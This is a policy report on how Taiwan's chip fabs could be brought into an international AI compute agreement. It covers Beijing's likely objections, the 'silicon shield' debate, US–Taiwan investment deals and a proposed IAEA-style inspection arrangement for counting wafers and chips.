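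Beijing's conduct suggests three further conditions. When Taiwan's access has to be renewed, Beijing uses the renewal to reward or punish whoever governs Taiwan, as it did when Taiwan's invitations to the World Health Assembly ended. Beijing also objects more to ministers and titles than to engineers. And it has been most flexible where refusing would hurt its own interests, although the main evidence is the IAEA, where its motives are partly guesswork.

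Some cases do not fit this pattern. Beijing usually wants to enter first, but Taiwan was already in the Asian Development Bank when the PRC joined in 1986. Other members would not expel Taiwan, so Beijing settled for a change of name. Taipei stayed away from two annual meetings in protest, then returned, and in 1989 its finance minister attended the meeting in Beijing. China had little to lose from Taiwan's absence, but it wanted to join the bank. China would gain from better reporting of outbreaks in Taiwan, yet it has kept Taiwan out of the World Health Assembly.

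Beijing's defence of that exclusion suggests what it would prefer for chips. In May 2026 a spokesperson for its Taiwan Affairs Office said that China had made "proper arrangements" for Taiwan's part in global health, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*, a translation by researchers at George Mason University. He pointed to WHO's technical channels and to a separate channel for reporting diseases across the strait. Beijing could likewise describe production reports and visits to fabs as technical contacts that make a seat for Taiwan unnecessary.

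### A seat as evidence of statehood

Beijing would first object that states make security agreements, so giving Taiwan a seat in one would suggest that it is a state. In September 2026, after some Panamanian legislators set up a group for exchanges with Taiwan, China's foreign ministry opposed official contact "of any form" between Taipei and China's diplomatic partners. Xinhua's *China opposes any official engagements between its diplomatic partners and Taiwan authorities* (2026) reported that the ministry called the group a serious violation of the one-China principle, even though Panama's president had already said that the legislators did not speak for his government. A disclaimer in a compute agreement would therefore not prevent a protest.

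Beijing's own legal argument weakens the objection. Its 2000 white paper maintained that Taiwan's long separation from the mainland had not given it "a status and rights in international law". If decades of self-government did not make Taiwan a state, neither could a seat under a text that expressly denies any effect on its status. Beijing can answer that other governments might still conclude from the seat that Taiwan is a state, and that many small agreements have a cumulative effect. These concerns are political, and drafting can reduce but not remove them.

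Beijing also protests far more often than it breaks off talks. On 16 January 2026, after Washington and Taipei reached their trade deal, China's foreign ministry opposed any agreement with Taiwan that had "sovereign implications" or was official in nature (Zhao, *China opposes diplomatic partners signing any agreement of sovereign implication*, 2026). Washington's and Taipei's unofficial offices signed the deal four weeks later, with the US Trade Representative and Taiwan's vice-premier attending (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, 2026). The American and Chinese presidents still met in May, and agreed to build what the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs called "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The episode suggests that a protest need not end negotiations, though a bilateral deal is easier for Beijing to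 overlook than a seat for Taiwan in a body that China would have to join.

### One central government

A second objection follows from the 1993 white paper. If only a central government can represent a state, and Taiwan is part of China, then only Beijing can promise anything about Taiwan's chips.

Taipei and Washington would dispute that Taiwan is part of the PRC. But Beijing already accepts that a place it regards as Chinese can make some international commitments of its own. Article 151 of Hong Kong's Basic Law, the constitution that Beijing gave the territory, lets Hong Kong make agreements with foreign governments on trade, finance, shipping and several other subjects. Macao's Basic Law has a similar rule. Beijing would reply that both territories act with its permission, and that their powers do not extend to defence or to foreign affairs generally. Export licences and production reports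 fit this precedent fairly well because they are close to trade, but limits on which AI models a data centre may train fit it badly.

An older Chinese practice suggests how Beijing could give permission without Taipei having to ask. The 1993 white paper treats flights to Taiwan as a question of sovereignty, yet it allows private airlines to operate them if their governments consult Beijing first. Beijing had agreed to such flights by British, German and Canadian companies. Beijing could similarly tell the other founders of a compute agreement that it does not object to their making inspection arrangements with Taipei. Taipei would sign its own arrangements and ignore the statement, much as each side gave its own account of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The founders would need to record Beijing's consent as permanent, or Taiwan's access would again depend on who wins its elections.

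### Foreign inspectors on claimed territory

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called Taiwan an internal affair that "brooks no external interference" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Remarks on October 6, 2026*, 2026). On this view, inspectors who entered a Taiwanese fab with only Taipei's permission would be on Chinese soil without China's consent. They would also be treating Taipei as the sovereign, since a sovereign decides which foreign officials may enter.

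China has accepted hundreds of chemical weapons inspections, so foreign inspectors on its soil are not in themselves the problem. It would presumably have to accept chip inspectors at its own fabs too. If Beijing helped write the inspection rules, it could say that it had consented to inspections everywhere, including in Taiwan, while Taipei relied on its own consent.

Dealing with Taipei about inspections need not imply that Taiwan is sovereign either, because Beijing has made agreements with Taiwan itself. Each side signs through an association, so neither government has to sign. The associations' leaders signed several agreements in April 1993, and in 2011 the associations agreed to share information on nuclear safety and notify each other of accidents. These agreements show that Beijing can accept technical commitments from Taiwan. They are less useful for predicting when it would do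 so, because Beijing made them when it thought Taipei accepted some version of one China, and it cut off regular contacts after 2016.

### Export controls under another name

Of Beijing's objections, negotiators should take the one about export controls most seriously, because it would remain even if everyone agreed on Taiwan's status. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Taipei increasingly helps enforce the restrictions. An inspection system that Washington supported could provide better data for enforcing those controls and make them look more legitimate.

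Beijing has complained about this repeatedly:

- In May 2025 a spokesperson accused President Lai of economic decoupling for promoting a "non-red supply chain" in chips, meaning one without China (Xinhua's *Mainland slams DPP's push for 'non-red supply chain' in semiconductor industry* (2025)).
- In June 2025 another promised firm measures to protect cross-strait trade after Taipei had listed Huawei and SMIC (MLex's *China criticizes Taiwan for adding Huawei, SMIC to strategic export-control list* (2025)).
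- In December 2025, after Taiwan attended the first Pax Silica summit, a third objected to Washington "providing a stage" for separatists, as CGTN (2025) reported. He added that a "democratic supply chain" broke market principles.
- In January 2026 he called the US–Taiwan trade deal a contract in which Taiwan sold itself, according to Taiwan Security Monitor.

Much of this is Beijing's attempt to persuade voters in Taiwan that Lai is giving their industry away. But it also matches what China asks for in AI diplomacy. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, opposes both exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai.

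A compute agreement could meet this objection only by treating American and Chinese buyers alike. Taiwan would report every AI chip, whoever bought it, and the inspectorate would give Washington and Beijing the same figures. A declared data centre in China would have the same right to buy chips as one in Texas. Scher and colleagues come close to this, since their draft restricts sales only to countries outside the agreement. They list the loss of America's lead in AI among the drawbacks of their proposal, but Beijing would count that as a benefit. Beijing's objection would still be correct unless Washington relaxed its present controls for a Chinese party and released Taiwan from its new promise to keep advanced chips from China.

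### Signing on Taiwan's behalf

Beijing would probably propose instead that the PRC sign for the whole of China. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs has argued that the PRC "naturally" represents all of China in international relations, and Beijing could cite its practice for Hong Kong and Macao.

Under Article 153 of Hong Kong's Basic Law, Beijing decides whether a treaty it has joined will apply in the territory, after asking the local government for its views. Macao's Basic Law sets the same procedure. Before Britain handed Hong Kong over in 1997, Beijing sent the UN a list of more than 200 treaties that would apply there. The PRC itself had not joined some of them, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Conversely, the UN convention on contracts for the sale of goods has bound mainland China since 1988, but Beijing extended it to Hong Kong only in 2022.

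This works because the Hong Kong and Macao governments can carry out what Beijing accepts by passing the necessary laws and having their customs officers enforce them. Beijing has no such government in Taiwan. The 2000 white paper offers Taiwan a looser version of Hong Kong's system, but that would help inspectors only after unification. The offer also has little support on the island. In an April 2025 poll for Taiwan's government, 84.4% of respondents opposed "one country, two systems", the formula behind Hong Kong's status, according to *Chapter 11* of the 2025 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. A Taiwanese government that admitted inspectors because Beijing had signed the agreement would be accepting that formula in practice.

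Signing for Taiwan would also create a legal problem for Beijing. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party for its entire territory unless the parties intended otherwise. If Beijing insisted that Taiwan was included, it would be responsible whenever TSMC failed to file a report or Taipei turned away an inspector, and would be in breach from the first day. If it excluded Taiwan until unification, as it delayed applying the sales convention to Hong Kong, most of the world's advanced AI chips would go uncounted.

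The founders could still let the PRC attach a declaration that it considers Taiwan part of its territory, while Taipei delivers a separate instrument accepting the inspections. Inspectors would have access under Taipei's instrument, and the declaration would not change anyone's duties under the agreement. This would preserve Beijing's claim without requiring Taipei to endorse it.

### What Beijing would gain from inspections

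Beijing might accept such an arrangement because it would otherwise know too little about American computing power. Washington can question the American companies that buy Taiwan's chips and has its own channel to Taipei. Beijing has neither source of information, so it would learn more from independent inspections in Taiwan than Washington would.

The server-smuggling case of August 2026 shows how accurate the count would have to be. Each of the 74 eight-chip servers that allegedly reached China had roughly as much computing power as the draft agreement allows in an undeclared group. One such server could complete an illegally large training run in about two years, and all 74, linked efficiently, could finish it in about ten days. The same calculation applies to an undeclared data centre in the United States. A count that missed about 600 chips could therefore miss a serious violation, so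 Beijing would have good reason to want inspectors in the fabs as well as a yearly figure from Taipei.

Chinese trade policy offers some indirect evidence that needing Taiwan's chips can restrain Beijing. China raised tariffs on 12 Taiwanese petrochemical products before Taiwan's 2024 election and on 134 other products after Lai took office, but it left semiconductors alone. The USCC thinks this is because Chinese factories need them. The commission is a critic of Beijing, but its explanation is plausible, since tariffs on chips would raise costs for Chinese manufacturers.

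Beijing might still reject an agreement. Inspections would apply to Chinese fabs too, and Beijing may value secrecy there more than information about Taiwan. It may also prefer to catch up with the United States without any limits. No Chinese official seems to have publicly discussed inspecting Taiwan's fabs, so the case that Beijing would accept rests on its interests rather than on any promise.

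Beijing might also use the talks to seek concessions on Taiwan. In June 2025 Wei Leijie, a professor at Xiamen University, argued that President Trump's transactional approach gave China a "once-in-a-century opportunity" for a deal over the island, the USCC reports. Wei does not speak for the government, and Chinese scholars disagree about how urgent the Taiwan question is. But if Washington needed China's signature badly enough, Beijing could ask for a statement against Taiwan's independence, or fewer arms sales, in return for letting inspectors into the fabs. Taipei would then have a strong reason to keep the inspectors out. American negotiators should refuse from the start to discuss Taiwan's status in the same talks.

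### Founder, late joiner or outsider

Beijing's power over Taiwan's place would depend on when it joined.

If China co-founded the agreement with a veto, as Scher and colleagues propose, it could shape all the wording on Taiwan. That would make the text harder to negotiate, but Beijing could not later claim that others had imposed it. Their draft would still give each founder many chances to obstruct the agreement after its founding. It also requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors before any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations. In a Taiwanese data centre, Chinese officials would then be deciding which large training runs Taiwan may carry out. A founding text should therefore require inspections in Taiwan to continue unless every Council member votes to end them, and let neutral inspectors act there on behalf of both founders.

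If China joined the agreement later, Taiwan's arrangement would already be in operation. Beijing accepted existing arrangements at the ADB and the IAEA, where it got Taiwan relabeled but not removed. But in 1971 it demanded and got Taipei's removal from the UN and many of its agencies. The ADB and IAEA arrangements seem to have survived because enough other governments wanted to keep them. Early members of a compute agreement would need to be equally firm. They would also have to limit their own computing for some years without knowing what China was doing, which Washington is unlikely to accept.

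If China stayed outside, it would have no veto over Taiwan's participation, and Washington and its allies could use their existing offices to bring Taiwan in. But Beijing could still influence the other members. By January 2025, 119 countries had endorsed its one-China principle and its claim to Taiwan, up from 51 two years earlier, according to the USCC. Those countries make up 62% of the UN's members, and many would hesitate to join a treaty alongside Taiwan. Inspections would also, in effect, enforce export controls against China. This agreement would be the easiest for Taiwan to enter, but it would not limit China's own AI development.

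## What Taiwan would gain or lose: the "silicon shield"

Taipei would also have to want a compute agreement. Many people in Taiwan believe that the island's chip industry protects it from attack, and an agreement could weaken or strengthen this "silicon shield". The effect would depend on whether the industry does deter an attack and, if so, how.

### Addison's argument

The phrase goes back to the technology journalist Craig Addison. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) argued that China would "have to think long and hard" before attacking, because war would cut off Taiwanese hardware from companies such as IBM and Dell and wipe trillions of dollars off stock markets. He also thought that American dependence on this hardware made US intervention "highly probable". He compared such an intervention to the Gulf War of 1991, which he thought had more to do with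 Kuwait's oil than with its democracy. His book *Silicon Shield* followed in 2001. According to the Taipei Times, Andy Grove of Intel called the idea "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction".

Addison wrote about computers and network equipment as well as chips, and most of the harm he described would have fallen on America and its allies. In later versions of the argument, China needs the chips too. The two claims to test are that the need for chips deters China and that it would bring the United States into a war.

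### China's need for the chips

China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan, according to Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu, in Asia Times. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's output in 2024, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. TSMC's chairman argued in 2022 that the company's place in the Chinese economy was a deterrent, the Taipei Times reported.

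An official at the science park where TSMC has its headquarters told Daily Maverick (2025) that without the industry, "I guess China would attack Taiwan much earlier." This can only be a guess, because Beijing also held back from invading for decades before TSMC opened in 1987. The absence of a war since then is therefore weak evidence that the chip industry deters one.

Roy doubts that chips would decide whether China goes to war over Taiwan. He expects a Chinese leader to fight, whatever the economic cost, if Taiwan seemed to be leaving for good and the leader feared losing power as a result. His best example is Hong Kong. Beijing took it back, although many observers in the early 1980s had expected China to renew Britain's lease on most of the territory because it made money for China. From 2020, Beijing dismantled Hong Kong's civil liberties at some risk to its economy.

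China may also be reducing its dependence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* reports that Chinese regulators are considering a ban on companies such as Huawei and Alibaba using foreign foundries for advanced chips. American export controls already keep many of TSMC's best AI chips out of China. The first claim is therefore weakest for the chips a compute agreement would cover. The ordinary chips in Chinese cars and appliances probably do more than AI chips to deter an attack.

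Some critics think the fabs make an attack more likely, because China might want to capture them. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, agree that control of TSMC could end Chinese AI developers' shortage of computing power. But China seems unlikely to capture TSMC in working order, because it would need the company's engineers to keep working and foreign suppliers to keep delivering, and the lithography machines might not run for even a day without skilled staff.

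It would be much easier for China to destroy the fabs and leave the United States without chips. Roy also mentions that Beijing might attack to cut off the supply if it believed Washington was about to win a decisive race in AI. He doubts that China would start a war over technology alone, but this version of the theory is the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't require China to run the fabs.

### America's need for the chips

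American dependence on Taiwan has grown, while China's may be shrinking. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 suppliers and other partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip.

But Washington's interest in Taiwan is much older than the chip industry. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the shield a myth, noting that the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945. This should reassure Taiwan as long as the older reasons still hold, but Roy is not sure they do. Earlier administrations saw Taiwan as essential to America's position in Asia, whereas President Trump accuses it of having "stolen" the chip industry. If chips were the only reason to defend Taiwan, Washington could remove that reason by making them elsewhere. Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential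 candidate, suggested in 2023 that America could abandon Taiwan once it no longer needed the island's fabs.

Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, warns of the opposite danger, that chips could draw America into the conflict. Addison's comparison with Kuwait is also imperfect, because an oil well can burn and still produce oil later, while a war would probably stop the fabs for years, whoever won. America's need for chips therefore gives it a strong reason to prevent a war but less reason to join one that has already begun.

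### The bargaining of 2026

Trump's dealings with Xi Jinping are the best recent evidence of how firmly Washington supports Taiwan. The two met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

In Beijing, Xi warned of "clashes and even conflicts" if Washington mishandled the Taiwan question. Trump then told Fox News that he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan and that its approval "depends on China". Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) quotes William Yang of the International Crisis Group, who feared that Taiwan would be bargained over without being included in the talks. Taiwan's presidential office replied that American policy had not changed and that US law provides for arms sales.

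In June an American diplomat, Michael DeSombre, tried to repair the damage by confirming the Six Assurances, promises Washington made to Taipei in 1982 (Sim, 2026, *Trump backs ‘Six Assurances’ to Taiwan but no arms sale timeline*). One was that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. DeSombre gave no date for the arms package.

According to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), Beijing was then believed to have threatened to cancel the September summit if Trump approved the sale. The summit went ahead with the sale still unapproved. Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) cited analysts who expected the later meetings to delay the sale further. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reported that the White House was still holding the package when the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

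The delay to the weapons hurt Taiwan, but Taipei does not seem to have lost anything in the official wording. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Trump used the usual American phrase, that the United States "does not support" Taiwan's independence. Beijing had reportedly been asking for "opposes", which would deny Taiwan a choice about its future.

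Xi also used the Shenzhen meeting to call for cooperation on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. The presidents already discuss both Taiwan and AI when they meet, so it will be hard to keep Taiwan's status out of talks on AI. A compute agreement would give Beijing something new to offer, and Trump has said publicly that he regards some support for Taiwan as negotiable.

Before details of the Shenzhen talks emerged, Taiwan's government said the island was not their focus (Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026)). Others in Taiwan were less calm. Trump and Xi also held a joint meeting with Vladimir Putin, and Tzeng Wei-feng, a scholar in Taipei, linked this to smaller countries' fear that great powers will discuss their affairs without them (EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026)). No evidence has emerged of a secret deal over Taiwan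 or its chips, but Taipei still has good reason to ask for written guarantees before any talks on compute begin.

### The move to Arizona

Washington is also trying to move chip production to the United States, which could weaken both parts of the shield. Its main tool is the investment memorandum of January 2026, whose terms the two sides describe differently.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, Taiwanese companies will make at least $250 billion of new direct investments in American chip, energy and AI projects, and Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion of credit guarantees for further investment. BowerGroupAsia's *Taiwan Secures Favorable US Tariff Terms as Semiconductor Investments Expand* explains that Taipei calls the credit guarantee figure a ceiling. Lu (2026) reports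 in *Taiwan says Lutnick’s US$500B investment claim is misleading* that Taiwan's premier also objected to adding the two sums together.

He had a point, because a guarantee costs the government money only if a borrower fails to repay. The Taipei Times reports that the government will cover up to half of each participating bank's loans. The scheme has also started small, with a first pool of $1.375 billion from 15 banks and a government agency, according to Focus Taiwan's *Applications for U.S. investment credit guarantee program to start in July* (2026).

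Not all of the $250 billion in company investment is new, either. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it included $100 billion that TSMC had pledged in 2025 (The Standard's *Taiwan aims to be strategic AI partner with US under tariff deal*). Fortune counts all $165 billion that TSMC had promised by then toward the total, which would leave only $85 billion new. TSMC has since promised another $100 billion, for a total of $265 billion, according to China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). But by September 2026, Taiwan's economics ministry had approved only $44 billion of TSMC's American investments since 2020, Focus Taiwan reported.

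The memorandum's tariff terms give companies a reason to keep building. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of any special tariff on chips. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a plant for 10,000 wafers a month could bring in the equivalent of 25,000 wafers a month during construction and 15,000 afterward.

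Production in Arizona is still far behind these plans. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reported in May that one of six planned fabs was operating and that a large share of the chips on each wafer worked. Washington wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Taipei has called moving 40% of its capacity "impossible". Washington's figure is a share of American demand, while Taipei's is a share of Taiwan's capacity, and new American fabs could supply much of the American market without Taiwan closing any of its own.

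Taipei also tries to keep the newest technology at home. Taiwanese officials have long expected TSMC's foreign plants to stay at least one generation behind its newest process, and more recently have spoken of two. In March 2026, President Lai promised more broadly that "core technologies and R&D centers" would stay in Taiwan (Taiwan's Presidential Office's *President Lai meets Semiconductor Industry Association delegation* (2026)). If this policy holds, inspectors will find the most powerful new chips in Taiwan first, even after Arizona produces large numbers of older ones.

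### Taiwan's parties and companies

Both main parties oppose Lutnick's September 2025 proposal to move half of Taiwan's chip production to the United States, and Taiwan's vice-premier rejected it within days. But the parties disagree about the investments already under way.

Lai's DPP government presents them as a way to bind the United States closer to Taiwan. In November 2026 Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Taiwan was an "indispensable" partner for the United States in its competition with China over AI, China Money Network reported. Taipei is offering to help the United States win that competition, and a compute agreement that limited both the United States and China would make the offer less valuable.

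The opposition KMT has called for TSMC to suspend its American investments. KMT politicians warned in 2020 that "TSMC will surely become USMC", and former president Ma Ying-jeou later accused the government of selling the company as a "protection fee". The smaller Taiwan People's Party said it was "highly concerned" about the January deal, according to Focus Taiwan's *Scholars, firms upbeat about Taiwan semiconductor sector despite opposition concerns* (2026).

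Companies were more positive. TSMC welcomed a stable trade agreement, and two firms that equip chip plants said the guarantees would help them raise money. Riley Walters of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Focus Taiwan that demand was growing so fast that the American plants would not replace Taiwan's.

None of the parties seems to have taken a public position on international chip inspections. The KMT might be more willing than the DPP to accept Chinese participation, since it favours closer ties with Beijing. Its chair, Cheng Li-wun, visited Beijing in April 2026 and the United States in June, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) names her as one of three possible KMT candidates for president. But the KMT accuses the government of giving TSMC away to Washington, and it could easily make the same accusation if the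 government opened TSMC's fabs to inspectors. The KMT and the Taiwan People's Party together hold a majority in the legislature, which would almost certainly have to approve inspections.

### What an agreement could cost Taiwan

Taiwan's most direct loss would come from a limit on AI chip output. Roy estimates that semiconductors account for about 15% of Taiwan's economy. TSMC could use some of the spare capacity for phone and computer chips, which use the same processes, and scarcity might raise the price of the AI chips it was still allowed to make. Neither would help much if limits on AI training also reduced demand. TSMC would then have paid for fabs and packaging lines it could not fill.

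If an agreement capped the world's production of AI chips, how it divided the cap between countries could matter even more to Taiwan than the size of the cap. Washington would have a strong incentive to fill the American share first. TSMC might earn the same revenue from chips made in Arizona while Taiwan lost jobs, taxes and whatever protection the fabs provide. Taipei should therefore insist on an allowance for plants in Taiwan, not just for TSMC as a company, and on a right to refuse any cut to that allowance.

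Inspections could also expose trade secrets. To estimate chip output from the number of wafers processed, inspectors would need to know TSMC's yields, from which a competitor could learn a great deal about its costs and technical problems. The governments most likely to supply inspectors, China and the United States, each have a competitor to support. China has SMIC, and the Lowy Institute cites Trump's proposal to invest public money in Intel as a sign that Washington does not want to rely on TSMC alone. Chinese inspectors would also worry Taipei because a detailed plan of a fab would help anyone who wanted to sabotage it.

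Tracking would reveal who had bought the chips and how many. TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with each other, and a sudden large order could disclose a new product months before its launch. Roger Chifeng Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield* counts the trust of customers such as Apple and NVIDIA among TSMC's main strengths. A leak of the inspectorate's records could damage that trust even if TSMC had done nothing wrong. The agreement would need to restrict these records to the inspectors and allow only totals to be published.

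### What Taiwan could get in return

The clearest gain would be a defence if Washington blamed Taiwan for failing to enforce its controls or Beijing accused it of secretly supplying American companies. With an independent record of each chip's first buyer and destination, Taipei could show that a chip had left its territory lawfully and was diverted elsewhere. In the server-smuggling case of August 2026, for example, prosecutors traced most of the diverted machines through Indonesia.

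Taiwan would also gain a formal role in setting the rules for an industry it dominates. It now has to adopt many rules made by others. Even in Pax Silica, it takes part without being a signatory.

An agreement would probably improve Taiwan's security modestly. As China buys fewer advanced chips from Taiwan, it has less to lose if the fabs stop. Inspections would give China a different reason to keep them running, because an attack would end its best source of information about American computing power. An agreement could also reduce China's fear that America is about to win the race for advanced AI, which is the most plausible reason for China to destroy the fabs.

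This works only while Beijing believes that the count is accurate and the limits are being followed. Foreign inspectors might make an attack more awkward, but they can leave, and their presence would hardly stop a Chinese leader who had decided to take Taiwan for political reasons. Taipei would be unwise to accept inspections in place of weapons, or to let Washington present them as a substitute.

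### How much Taiwan could demand

Taiwan's chips give it less bargaining power than its market share suggests. It relies on the United States for most of its arms, and on Dutch lithography machines and American design software to make its chips. The Stimson Center reports that Chinese companies supply nearly all the industry's gallium and germanium, and that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. Liu concludes that Taiwan runs the industry's most sensitive plants but controls few of its chokepoints. Taiwan's standing as a "trusted supplier" also depends on following American export controls.

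Taipei could not credibly threaten to stop selling chips to America, because doing so would wreck Taiwan's economy and anger the government that arms it. It could much more easily refuse to admit inspectors, because chip production would continue and no other government could grant them access. Washington might respond by delaying weapons or equipment. In 1977 it used Taiwan's dependence on the United States to make Taipei suspend operation of a research reactor. That pressure would be harder to apply now that Taiwan is a democracy, because Lai could truthfully say that an opposition-controlled legislature would reject inspections unless Taiwan had a say in the rules.

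Taiwan would still struggle to get a veto over the whole agreement, because neither Washington nor Beijing would let it block rules for their own data centres. It has a much better chance of getting a vote on inspections and output limits in its own fabs, and a written promise that nobody will discuss its status or its arms supply in the same negotiations. It should ask before the talks begin, and preferably before more of the Arizona fabs are running, because each new American fab gives Washington another place to count chips without Taipei's permission.

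## A three-party inspection arrangement for chip plants, worked through

Scher and colleagues suggested inspecting chip plants in Taiwan much as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities there, but they did not draft the terms. The terms below are an illustration written for this report, and no government has proposed them. The parties are an international inspectorate, the United States and the authorities in Taipei.

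The arrangement would need two texts. The first, between the unofficial American and Taiwanese offices, AIT and TECRO, would give American officials a right to inspect plants in Taiwan that make AI chips. No existing agreement seems to give them that right. Under the second, the inspectorate would take over the inspections, and Washington would suspend its own right for as long as the inspectorate could continue them. Nuclear inspections in Taiwan developed in the same order, with American checks first and the IAEA's later. Without the first text, Washington would have no right to resume inspections if the inspectorate failed.

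### The terms

The nuclear terms below come from the text that the IAEA published in 1972, and the chip terms adapt them.

| Feature | Nuclear agreement | Chip arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Nuclear material, equipment and facilities | Fabs, packaging plants, lithography machines, wafers, and chips until they reach a declared data centre |
| New production | Counts as listed from the moment Taiwan makes it | Each wafer counts as listed from its first processing step |
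| Shipments | Joint notice, normally within two weeks of arrival | Joint notice 14 days before departure, then confirmation on arrival |
| Transfers to other countries | Only if acceptable safeguards apply there | Only to a declared data centre or an inspected plant |
| Disputed figures | The IAEA's figure applies until the parties agree | The inspectorate's count applies until the parties agree |
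| Inspectors | Immunities | Immunities, guaranteed visas and permanent cameras |
| If the body cannot inspect | American rights revive | American rights revive, and every party gets the results |

Because wafers are listed automatically, a manager who takes one out early cannot argue that it was never on the inventory, as they could if a wafer counted only once the fab had reported it.

The notices would have to come earlier than in the nuclear agreement, because a crate of chips could change hands several times in two weeks. Taiwan imported its nuclear supplies from a few countries but sends chips to many, so Taipei would give each notice jointly with the government at the destination, and neither government could hide a shipment without the other's help.

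The nuclear agreement also includes a separate list of material that the IAEA has exempted from inspection. A chip inventory would need a similar list for test wafers and rejects. There would also be an American inventory, as in the nuclear agreement. It should include the fabs in Arizona; otherwise Taipei would be accepting inspections that rival plants avoided.

### American tools as the legal basis

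The United States could attach conditions to Taiwan's reactors because it had supplied them and their fuel. American companies make many of the machines that process TSMC's wafers, and they produce much of the software and most of the designs for AI chips. The United States does not supply the wafers themselves, but it already uses such contributions to control goods made abroad under the foreign direct product rule.

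The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets two tests, and a foreign-made item has to meet only one of them. Either the item is the direct product of specified technology or software, or it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. A processor made in Taiwan can therefore fall under American regulations because of the machine that etched it. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the type of item, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

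The "rule" is a family of rules. In a guide for exporters, Timewell (2026) counts 11 types as of October 2026. The most relevant here cover advanced computing chips and certain companies on an American blacklist. Others cover chipmaking equipment and exempt shipments from Japan, an exemption the advanced computing rule lacks.

Washington can quickly change how it applies these rules. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had written to control exports of AI chips. A year later the Government Accountability Office found that the press release counted as a rule, and agencies must submit rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. An inspection system should not depend on a regulation whose status is this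 uncertain.

The rules also treat direct sales from Taiwan to China more strictly than sales from the United States. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing some AI chip exports to China case by case. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that exporters must first have the chips tested in the United States, and that officials will still normally refuse a licence to ship the same chips to China from abroad. A chip made in Taiwan therefore has a better chance of reaching China if it goes through the United States first. Beijing is unlikely to accept that in an agreement meant to treat the United States and China alike.

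Even at its widest, the rule lets Washington control sales but doesn't give it a right to enter a fab. BIS could make inspections a condition of its licences, or waive the licence requirement for chips from inspected plants. But many chips that stay in Taiwan or go to American buyers may not need a licence. Washington and Taipei could close this gap as they did for nuclear material, by agreeing to treat everything as if the United States had supplied it.

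That agreement belongs in the AIT–TECRO text. Beijing would not sign a treaty that endorsed an American claim to regulate goods made in other countries, and the inspectorate can rely on Taipei's consent instead.

### What inspectors could find out in a fab

Fab inspections have had less attention than data centre inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, only three of which include fab inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the fab would work technically, but they do not assess the legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, which are the main ones in Taiwan.

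Inspectors could begin by estimating a plant's maximum output. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests basing this estimate on the plant's floor area or number of lithography machines. The estimate is useful for spotting an undeclared production line but much too rough for counting wafers.

The inspectorate would have to watch the machines to count wafers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes instruments on the machines or their power supply, checks on what the fab buys, and permanent monitoring of the exits. A wafer missing from the fab's records would still have passed through lithography machines dozens of times, and the fab would still have bought the blank wafer, so anyone hiding it would have to falsify several records that different people keep.

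Exits are harder to monitor at chip plants than they were at missile plants. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving certain plants, but only vehicles large enough to hold a missile. A 30-centimetre wafer fits in a backpack, so inspectors would need to know that guards searched people and parcels as well as lorries.

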